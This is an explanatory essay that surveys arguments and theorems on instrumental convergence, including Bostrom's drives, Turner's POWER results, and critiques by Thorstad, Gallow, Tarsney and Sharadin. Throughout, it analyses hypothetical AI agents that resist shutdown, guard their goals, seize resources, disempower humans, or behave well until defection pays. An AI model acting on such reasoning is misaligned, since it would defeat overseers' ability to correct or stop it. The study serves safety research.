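# Are Open-Ended Problem Solvers Less Prone to Instrumental Convergence than Goal Maximizers?

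## What are goal maximizers, problem solvers and instrumental convergence?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and control over their surroundings. Its best-known statements are *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis has since become one of the main reasons to worry that a capable artificial intelligence could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal.

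The usual arguments for the instrumental convergence thesis concern a goal maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value by one fixed measure of outcomes. People do not obviously work like that. A scientist drops one question for a better one, and may end her career caring about things she had not heard of when she started. An agent like this is an open-ended problem solver. It has no fixed final objective, and it proposes problems, solutions and aims and revises them through criticism. Whether the thesis holds for such an agent depends on exactly what the thesis claims and which features of the maximizer the arguments rely on.

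### Ends, means and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Buying a plane ticket, for example, is usually an instrumental goal, because people do it in order to travel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational to the extent that she adopts suitable means to her ends. A means may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or it may only meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it.

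Having a goal does not commit someone to every means that would help achieve it. A person who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly there if she plans to go by sea. But she is incoherent if she intends to go, believes she will get there only if she intends to fly, and still does not intend to fly. Survival is nearly indispensable in this way for most long projects, but a continent's worth of computers is not.

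Most choices also involve uncertainty, and here the standard theory is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a maximizer deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it scores 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Without it, getting wet scores 0 and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the maximizer takes it.

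If the three outcomes keep their order but score 2, 4 and 8 instead, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The measure therefore has to capture how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them.

Maximizing expected utility doesn't require selfishness or greed, because the theory constrains how an agent chooses but leaves open what it cares about. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners can still maximize expected utility.

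It also explains how a maximizer comes to value means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. The agent values each position by the highest expected utility it can reach from there, and chooses between positions on that basis. These preferences over positions are its instrumental goals. Tarsney also makes the standard assumptions that the agent is certain its utilities will not change and certain it will keep maximizing.

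Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the drives, gave a reason to expect an advanced agent to be a maximizer. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own standards, and a clever rival could charge it for every leg. Omohundro expected a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove such weaknesses in advance, and so become more like a maximizer.

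That argument is weaker than it looks. Bostrom pointed out that if an agent expects to meet no exploiters, or declines bets, it loses little by leaving some incoherence in its beliefs and saves the effort of removing it. Tarsney assumes maximization for the sake of the model but doubts that such losses would force every well-optimized agent to maximize. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four major challenges to it, including incommensurable goods and aversion to risk. The maximizer is best treated as a model that some agents may fit closely and others badly.

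### The convergence thesis

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so allowing that scores very low by the robot's own measure, and the robot has reason to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to this step. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death, and it applies to other goals besides chess. Omohundro calls such behaviors drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

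Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner tug. Filing a tax return is useful for almost any life plan, and nobody has a drive to file one. Bostrom's own statement has two halves. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Bostrom discussed five of them:

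- Survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal preservation, which means acting now to make sure that one's later self keeps one's present goals. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. By the agent's present measure that would be a disaster, so it has reason to guard the measure. The argument covers final goals only; any sensible agent changes its subgoals when it learns something.
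- Better cognition. Clearer reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resources. Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project, and they can also pay for backups and defences.

Every item has exceptions, and Bostrom gave several. An agent may change its final goals so that others will trust its promises, or discard part of a goal if the storage it needs outweighs its likely importance. Cognition can also use more resources than it is worth. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, raises a more basic objection to goal preservation, arguing that instrumental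 rationality does not require it at all.

A maximizer can have reason to keep acquiring resources even when its goal is small. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check that check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if acquiring resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about and no other action has higher expected utility. It is still a maximizer because it maximizes the probability that its goal is met, so limiting the goal doesn't limit how far the agent goes in pursuing it.

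According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, showing that a strategy is convergent requires arguing that, for most goals, no better option lies outside it. Being better than nothing is not enough. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, and would be better than staying at home, but nobody should predict that she will buy it when another seller asks $400. "Acquire resources" meets the standard fairly easily because it is so general, whereas "acquire resources by mining with pickaxes" probably fails.

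The claim is also about what agents do by default. An agent with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for large effects on the world might well take only what it needs for the task. According to Arbital, such agents are possible, but someone has to build them that way on purpose.

### From useful to pursued

In Bostrom's statement, only the word "implying" connects the first half to the second, but the two need separate arguments. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first half Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several values would increase an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.

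Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, so Goal Realization holds for it. But it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals will not always sacrifice the others to advance one.

Even if Goal Pursuit is true, agents might pursue these values only to a limited degree. Most people seek money, for example, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument that power-seeking machines threaten human survival therefore needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither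 the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish this claim.

The bank example is persuasive about people, but a maximizer whose utilities gave enough weight to fairness would leave the bank alone too. Thorstad holds back in the example because of what he values, and Bostrom's imagined agents lack those values. A machine that values only the digits of pi would have no moral reason to hold back, so the example can't reassure anyone about it. The example does rightly put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the machines people actually build will be so single-minded.

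Goal Pursuit can also fail because of how an agent chooses, regardless of what it cares about. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that an agent optimizes its goals, often by maximizing expected utility. This assumption may be false of artificial agents, but Thorstad leaves that possibility aside.

### Ways of not being a maximizer

An agent can differ from a goal maximizer in how strongly it optimizes, in how it commits to its aims, or in whether it has a fixed aim. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold, rather than seeking the best one. A satisficing chess robot might play the first move it finds that gives it a 90 percent chance of winning. A planning agent has standing intentions that settle questions in advance and limit what it considers next. Once it has entered Saturday's tournament, it works out how to get there without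 repeatedly checking whether something else would score higher. An open-ended problem solver has no fixed aim. It might start with chess, find the openings stale, invent a variant with new rules and end up studying why people enjoy games. The physicist David Deutsch holds that creative minds work roughly this way, by conjecture and criticism.

Each of these agents departs from Tarsney's model in a different way. The satisficer does not look for the highest expected utility. The planning agent takes its past choices into account when it makes a new one, which Tarsney's maximizer never does. The problem solver cannot be certain that its utilities will stay the same, and may not have a single utility function at all. An agent can also combine these features. A planning agent can use maximization to choose its plans, and a problem solver can pursue its current problem as single-mindedly as any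 maximizer.

### What "less prone" could mean

Saying that one agent is less prone to instrumental convergence than another could mean that it has fewer of the relevant incentives, that its incentives are weaker, or that it acts on them less often. In the chess robot example, a robot that cares only about a single game has no incentive to stop anyone from pulling its plug once that game is over. A robot that also cares a little about tomorrow's games has a weak incentive. Another robot might have a strong incentive to guard its plug but not act on it, because it gives more weight to its owner's decision.

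A natural way to measure the strength of an incentive is by how much an agent would give up or risk to act on it. Tarsney describes a choice between accepting a weaker position and gambling on a more powerful one, where the gamble has a probability p of a bad outcome. Suppose an agent values the powerful position at 0.8, the weaker one at 0.7 and the bad outcome at 0. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 0.8 exceeds 0.7, which means p must be below 0.125. For an agent that values the powerful position at only 0.72, the limit drops to about 0.028. Both agents would take the more powerful position if it carried no risk, but they choose differently when p is between these two limits.

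An agent can have an incentive without acting on it. *Instrumental pressure*, a companion article to Arbital's entry, describes a system that could gain 1,000 units of utility from a strategy for evading its penalties. Its designers add a penalty for searching for such strategies, and the system decides not to search. The incentive remains, however, because the system could still get the 1,000 units through a method the penalty does not cover, such as building an outside calculator to do the search.

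Observed good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentives are few or small. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields more digits. If the situation changed so that destroying people would yield more digits, the agent would do that without any change in its goal.

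## What do the theorems prove about agents that maximize?

Good behaviour is weak evidence about an agent's incentives, so several researchers have tried to derive those incentives mathematically. The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fixed an environment, let the agent's goal vary, and showed that if the environment has certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

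### Optimal policies and POWER

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each state after taking a given action in the current one. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each time step it spends there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if two steps from now.

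A policy picks an action for every state. An optimal policy for a given reward function earns the highest expected total discounted reward, and V*(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s. An agent that follows an optimal policy is therefore a goal maximizer whose fixed measure is this total.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. V*(s) captures how well the agent can do by one reward function, so they average it over a distribution of reward functions:

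POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the present state and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor in front turns a total over an endless future into something like a reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door opens onto a hallway that leads to a single final state, A. The right door opens onto a hallway that leads to three final states, B, C and D, and the agent can choose which one to enter. Once the agent enters a final state, it stays there forever. The hallways carry no reward, and the rewards of the four final states are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

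Each final state is equally likely to be the best one, so the best lies behind the right door with probability 3/4, and an optimal agent goes right with that probability. In the left hallway, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 per step, the average of a single draw. In the right hallway it gets the highest of three draws. The expected highest of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), which here is 3/4. For these hallways the formula reduces to exactly those numbers, so POWER is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right. (The probability of going right and the POWER of the right hallway agree because a uniform draw falls below a number m with probability m.)

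### What "most goals" means

Drawing rewards uniformly is an arbitrary choice, and POWER depends heavily on it. If the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function that rewards only A, the left hallway has more POWER than the right. Turner and colleagues address this with orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states.

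An agent that earns 1 in A and 0 everywhere else goes left. If the 1 is in B, C or D instead, the agent goes right, so three of the four placements lead it through the right door. With four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them to the final states, and 18 of those put the highest reward on the right.

The proof swaps the rewards of A and B. If a reward function makes left strictly better, A has a higher reward than B, C and D. After the swap, B has the highest reward, so right is better. The swap turns each left-favouring function into a different right-favouring one, so at least as many functions favour right as left. Some functions, such as those that give C the highest reward, favour right both before and after the swap, so more functions favour right than left.

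Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that in every orbit at least as many members favour an option as favour its rival, so a tie counts. They prove that if the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of reward. An action that leads to the larger set of options is also optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent cannot reach either set another way. These results hold at every discount rate. However, the copy has to match exactly, including the timing of visits to each state, and few environments are that regular.

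A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average depends only on where an agent settles, whether in one state or in a cycle of states. Given two sets of such states and cycles, these agents tend to end up in the larger set. A model of a task often represents shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still settle in thousands of other states or cycles. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states of the game therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

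More POWER does not always mean a better choice. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while going northeast keeps two and has a POWER of 2/3. But northeast is the better choice with probability 2/3, because the northern route is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems also assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Without that knowledge, an agent may have options it doesn't know how to reach. For example, everyone has some policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. For an agent that has yet to learn how to reach most of its options, Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER based on the policies it can actually find. By this measure, a path with fewer options can offer more power, because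 the agent knows how to use them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the orbit argument to many decision rules that do not maximize.

### Taking resources

The orbit argument is about options, and an agent can have many options without owning much. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) deals with resources directly. As *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent has a utility function for the state of each one. The agent moves resources between regions and acts within them over a finite number of time steps, trying to maximize the total utility across all regions.

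A "cheap lunch" is a strategy for one region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes yields more. If the agent is indifferent to the region, using a cheap lunch there doesn't lower its utility. If the extra resources would also raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts new resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region only up to some limit and the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.

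Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each region by its number of 1s, multiplied by a weight. Suppose humans live in a region with weight 1 and another region has weight 5. Scrambling a 1 in the human region to make a new 1 in the other region loses 1 unit of value and gains 5, so the agent keeps doing it as long as it has 1s to scramble and 0s to flip.

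Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people are indifferent to coffee beans and still grind them up every morning. The weights are set outside the model, so designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow towards the humans. They could also give the agent bounded utilities, risk aversion or moral constraints.

But an agent can give the human region a large weight and still interfere with it. In the bit universe, such an agent sets many of the region's bits to 1 and burns the rest for energy, though the humans may not have wanted 1s. The designers would have to get the utility function right as well as the weight. The model therefore gives us good reason to expect a maximizer to interfere wherever doing so increases its utility, but no reason to think that human designers will choose the utility function badly.

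### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses ordinary decision theory and finds much weaker tendencies. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia likes it. These numbers all have the same expected value, and each is distributed symmetrically around it. They are also drawn independently, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. Sia then maximizes expected utility.

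In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. Gallow does find some biases when there are more acts or a series of choices.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow assumes that the utilities of worlds follow normal distributions with the same mean and spread. The spread in an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. For an act that is certain to produce one world, this square root is 1. For an act that could produce any of four worlds with equal probability, it is √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, because liked and disliked worlds partly average out. The act with the wider spread is more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and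 29 percent, compared with 33 percent each if there were no bias. This bias could make Sia less likely to choose self-improvement, since she cannot easily foresee what she would choose once she was cleverer.

Sia is also more likely to pick acts that lead to further choices. In the two-door example, she probably takes the right-hand door whether she commits to a whole plan at the outset or decides step by step. If she commits to a plan, three of her four options begin with that door. If she decides step by step, she compares A with the best of B, C and D.

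However, a bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and all the others begin with roulette, so if Sia chooses among whole plans, she will probably play, other things being equal.

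In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her take the first. She can keep her desires and take either prize, or change them and take the first. If these three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. An exception is when Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead. She can get what she wants only by letting her desires change, so she has no reason to protect them. The 2/3 result also assumes that she judges the change by her present desires, which an agent that revises its goals need not do.

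These biases don't make any particular act likely. When people are asked for a number between one and a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but very few choose either. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Much of this depends on letting Sia care about how outcomes come about. Each of Gallow's worlds includes the act that produced it, and its value is independent of the value of every other world. Getting rich and then making a hundred paperclips is therefore a different world from making them straight away, and Sia may love one and hate the other. An agent that cares about paperclips and little else would value the two nearly equally, and the money would look more useful. Gallow makes this assumption because real agents can have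 such preferences. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might dislike taking a break to seize the planet. The extent of the biases therefore depends on how much an agent's goals concern results rather than how they are achieved.

### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney attaches utility to final outcomes only, and allows different routes to reach the same outcome. Each position in a decision tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A more powerful position offers a wider set. Tarsney assumes that a random goal is as likely to favour any outcome as any other, that no goal has zero chance in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. What follows depends on what "wider" means:

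| The lotteries at the more powerful position... | A maximizer with a random goal... |
|---|---|
| include all those at the other, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| extend beyond those at the other in every direction | is certain to choose it |
| include a relabelled copy of those at the other, and more | is at least as likely to choose it |
| extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | is more likely to choose it |

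Survival usually counts as more powerful than death because a living agent's set of available lotteries roughly includes the dead agent's. A dead agent has one lottery left, whatever happens without it, and a living agent could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money or energy might extend the set in every direction, if it really helps with every possible aim.

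Real choices rarely fit these patterns, because most options close off something that another would leave open. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power could fix this. For example, when there are four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

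An agent that values one bad outcome at 0 and every other outcome at 1 can guarantee itself 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but gets only 5/6 by raising the probability of a good one. An agent that values a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 by ruling out another outcome and 1/2 by raising the probability of its favourite. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goal, and someone who knows nothing about that goal cannot say which position the agent will probably choose.

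Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have the highest expected utility available, whatever its goal. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. A maximizer would still turn down such power if its prospects without it were good enough, or if seeking it meant giving up too much. Tarsney thinks the convergence results may predict rather little in a world of many competing agents, where none can get close to such control.

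### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues in the 2026 paper that the orbit results cannot support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove results about options and shutdown, and Thorstad calls the step from those results to human disempowerment "premise shifting". An agent that wants to save the whales, for example, does better with more POWER but may not need to disempower anyone.

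Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with little discounting of future rewards would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

The best reply draws on Tarsney. Agents do not always have to compete for power: if several friends order a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, every one of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. If a maximizer in that position also has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, it may well have reason to disempower the others. This reply is sound, but it depends on facts about the agent's situation that are not part of the theorems.

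Thorstad also objects that the threat might be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the orbit theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If that prediction is right, designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a clever agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and counting states was never a good guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown.

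This defeats the counting argument, but not a different argument for the same conclusion. An agent can also count sheep outside Dreamland. If its goals concern the outside world, staying out offers it every lottery that Dreamland offers and more. Tarsney's inclusion result then implies that a maximizer with a random goal of this kind is more likely to stay out, however large Dreamland is. The argument fails for agents whose goals concern their own internal states, and it doesn't establish how much an agent would give up to stay out.

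Thorstad's most damaging objection is that agents act on their own goals, not on permutations of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make Thorstad a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more permutations that favour crime. But these extra permutations don't make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because people don't get their values by random permutation. A capable agent with reasonably good training might not get its values that way either.

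Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that counting every permutation equally is a choice, that some permutations are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Still, someone who knows nothing about how a maximizer got its goal should expect it to avoid shutdown in these environments, and needs evidence about its training to expect otherwise. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

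*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) builds on Turner's model to address training. Thorstad groups it with the theorems that most directly support the claim that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, rather than the claim that they seek power. The orbit argument alone does not show what goals training produces, so Thorstad's objection still applies to predicting the behavior of particular AI systems directly from that argument.

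### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the informal argument for convergence also has a gap. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. A natural reading is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what the act should be compared with.

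If an act promotes a goal only when it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But suppose Artie will get a job only by doing nothing, because any follow-up message would annoy the committee. Doing nothing then plainly promotes Artie's goal. Comparing the act with whatever Artie would otherwise do also gives strange results. Suppose a letter to the chair and a letter to the dean would each guarantee the job, and Artie would write one if not the other. Writing to the chair then makes the job no more likely, so by this test it does not promote getting the job.

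Sharadin's solution is to compare acts with each other. One act promotes a goal relative to another if it makes success more likely than the other would. Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal relative to acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if those are the agent's only two choices. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be worrying in many more situations, but many goals give no reason to do it. Somebody who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is no better off with a million dollars than with one dollar. According to Sharadin, the argument also fails if we measure promotion by how closely the world fits the goal instead of by probability.

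The best reply is that a maximizer compares all its options at once and acts on very small differences between them, as Bostrom's agent does when it keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The gum buyer is different mainly because the goal includes a deadline, and getting rich takes time.

Sharadin is still right that the alternatives matter. Whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones depends on the goal, what the agent must give up to get them, and how much uncertainty they would remove. Bostrom's general argument doesn't establish any of these. The reply also works only for an agent that will take extreme measures for a tiny gain.

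### Which assumptions belong to the agent

The results about random or permuted goals all assume that, before we consider how an agent came about, it is as likely to favour any one outcome as any other. Design and training can break this symmetry for any kind of agent. The other assumptions concern either how a maximizer chooses or what its environment is like. A satisficer or an open-ended problem solver might not choose the way a maximizer does, but could still face the same environmental conditions.

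Assumptions about maximizing:

- The agent takes the best option, however narrow its lead. In the two-door example, it goes wherever the top reward is, even if A and B differ by a thousandth.
- It has one measure of outcomes, and it expects to go on using that measure. It therefore judges later choices, and any change to its goals, by what it wants now.
- It values a position by the best it could do from there. This requires it to know its options and to expect that it will use them well.
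- It looks only at what lies ahead, not at what it has already decided. Gallow's bias towards further choices does not need this, since it also holds for an agent that commits to a plan.

Assumptions about the environment alone:

- One path offers everything that another offers, perhaps under different labels, and something more.
- Some steps are irreversible, and shutdown leads nowhere else.
- Resources from one place are useful in another, and taking them yields more than it uses up.
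- For the strongest conclusions, some path gives the agent a good chance of near-absolute power.

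## Does settling for "good enough" remove the pursuit of power?

A maximizer has reason to acquire resources whenever they would improve its prospects even slightly. A satisficer seems to lose that reason once it finds an option that reaches its threshold, but whether it does so depends on how it searches and how it chooses among options that are good enough.

### Stopping at the first acceptable option

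In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, an agent who knows the options, ranks every outcome and works out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people can do these calculations in choices of any complexity. They often set an aspiration level, the lowest payoff they regard as satisfactory, and look for an option that reaches it.

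Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. Even a rational seller might not insist on the $25,000, because offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

Satisficing can also save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

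In a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) treats the agent as choosing the first satisfactory option it evaluates, so its choice can depend on the order in which it searches. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. The agent's aspiration level, the threshold for a satisfactory option, tends to rise when such options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

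### Choosing at random among acceptable options

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied a different satisficer, one that considers all its options at once and picks at random, with equal probability, among those that reach the threshold. They found that the earlier results about optimal policies don't require optimality, because a weaker property they call retargetability is enough.

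In the two-door example, the left door leads to room A and the right door to rooms B, C and D. Call these two sets of rooms Left and Right. A decision rule takes a setting θ, such as the agent's reward function, and returns the probability p that the agent ends up in each set. The rule is retargetable from Left to Right if some permutation φ reverses every preference for Left:

if p(Left | θ) > p(Right | θ), then p(Right | φθ) > p(Left | φθ)

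For a maximizer, swapping the rewards of A and B does this, and so does swapping A with C or with D. Suppose n permutations do it and no two of them ever produce the same new setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit of reshuffled settings:

number of settings that favour Right ≥ n × number of settings that favour Left

The proof extends the earlier swapping argument. It matches each setting that favours Left with n settings that favour Right, and no setting that favours Right is matched twice. In the two-door example, n is 3.

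The satisficer obeys the same inequality. Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 24 ways to assign them to rooms. With a threshold of 0.5, two rooms are acceptable. In half of the assignments A is one of them, and the satisficer is equally likely to go left or right. In the other half both acceptable rooms are on the right, so it goes right. Other thresholds give different counts:

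| Threshold | Acceptable rooms | Assignments favouring right | Ties | Assignments favouring left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8 the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximizer, because only the best room meets it. Averaged over the 24 assignments, the satisficer goes right with probability 3/4 in every row, so lowering the threshold doesn't make it favour the left.

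Many other rules obey the inequality. An agent that always takes the worst option obeys it, since minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. So do an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, and a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, whose probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the option's expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the inequality holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the larger set contains n relabelled copies of the smaller one and the relabelling leaves the full set of options unchanged. The result covers, for example, an agent that picks the option whose expected utility is closest to 7.

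### What the count measures

An agent that picks one of the four rooms with equal probability also goes right three times in four. Because it ignores its reward function, it is more likely to go right than left in all 24 assignments. Turner and Tadepalli count this agent as retargetable, but only trivially, because it has no preference for the left to reverse.

But the random chooser has no goal, and so no instrumental goals either. Even if the right-hand door were very expensive to open, the chooser would go through it just as often. The inequality therefore measures how often a choice falls on the side with more outcomes when the rule treats outcomes equally, not how much an agent values having more options. This can still matter for safety, because an agent that pursues a randomly chosen distant outcome may have to gain power to reach it, whether or not it cares about power.

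The result also depends on what the agent chooses between. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. If the random chooser tosses a coin to pick one of the two doors, instead of picking a room at random, it goes right only half the time.

They give a similar example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down a ladder leads to death. A rule retargetable over first actions will tend to choose one of the other four and die, but a maximizer whose goals concern later outcomes will usually climb down.

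Reaching distant outcomes takes skill. According to Turner and Tadepalli, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing its reward cannot redirect it to other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve, because an algorithm is more useful if people can use it for many tasks.

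More options raise a satisficer's chance of finding an acceptable room. Suppose it has to choose a hallway before it learns the rewards, which are again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the left hallway contains an acceptable room with probability 0.9 and the right hallway with probability 0.999. With a threshold of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.875. With a threshold of 0.99, they are 0.01 and about 0.03.

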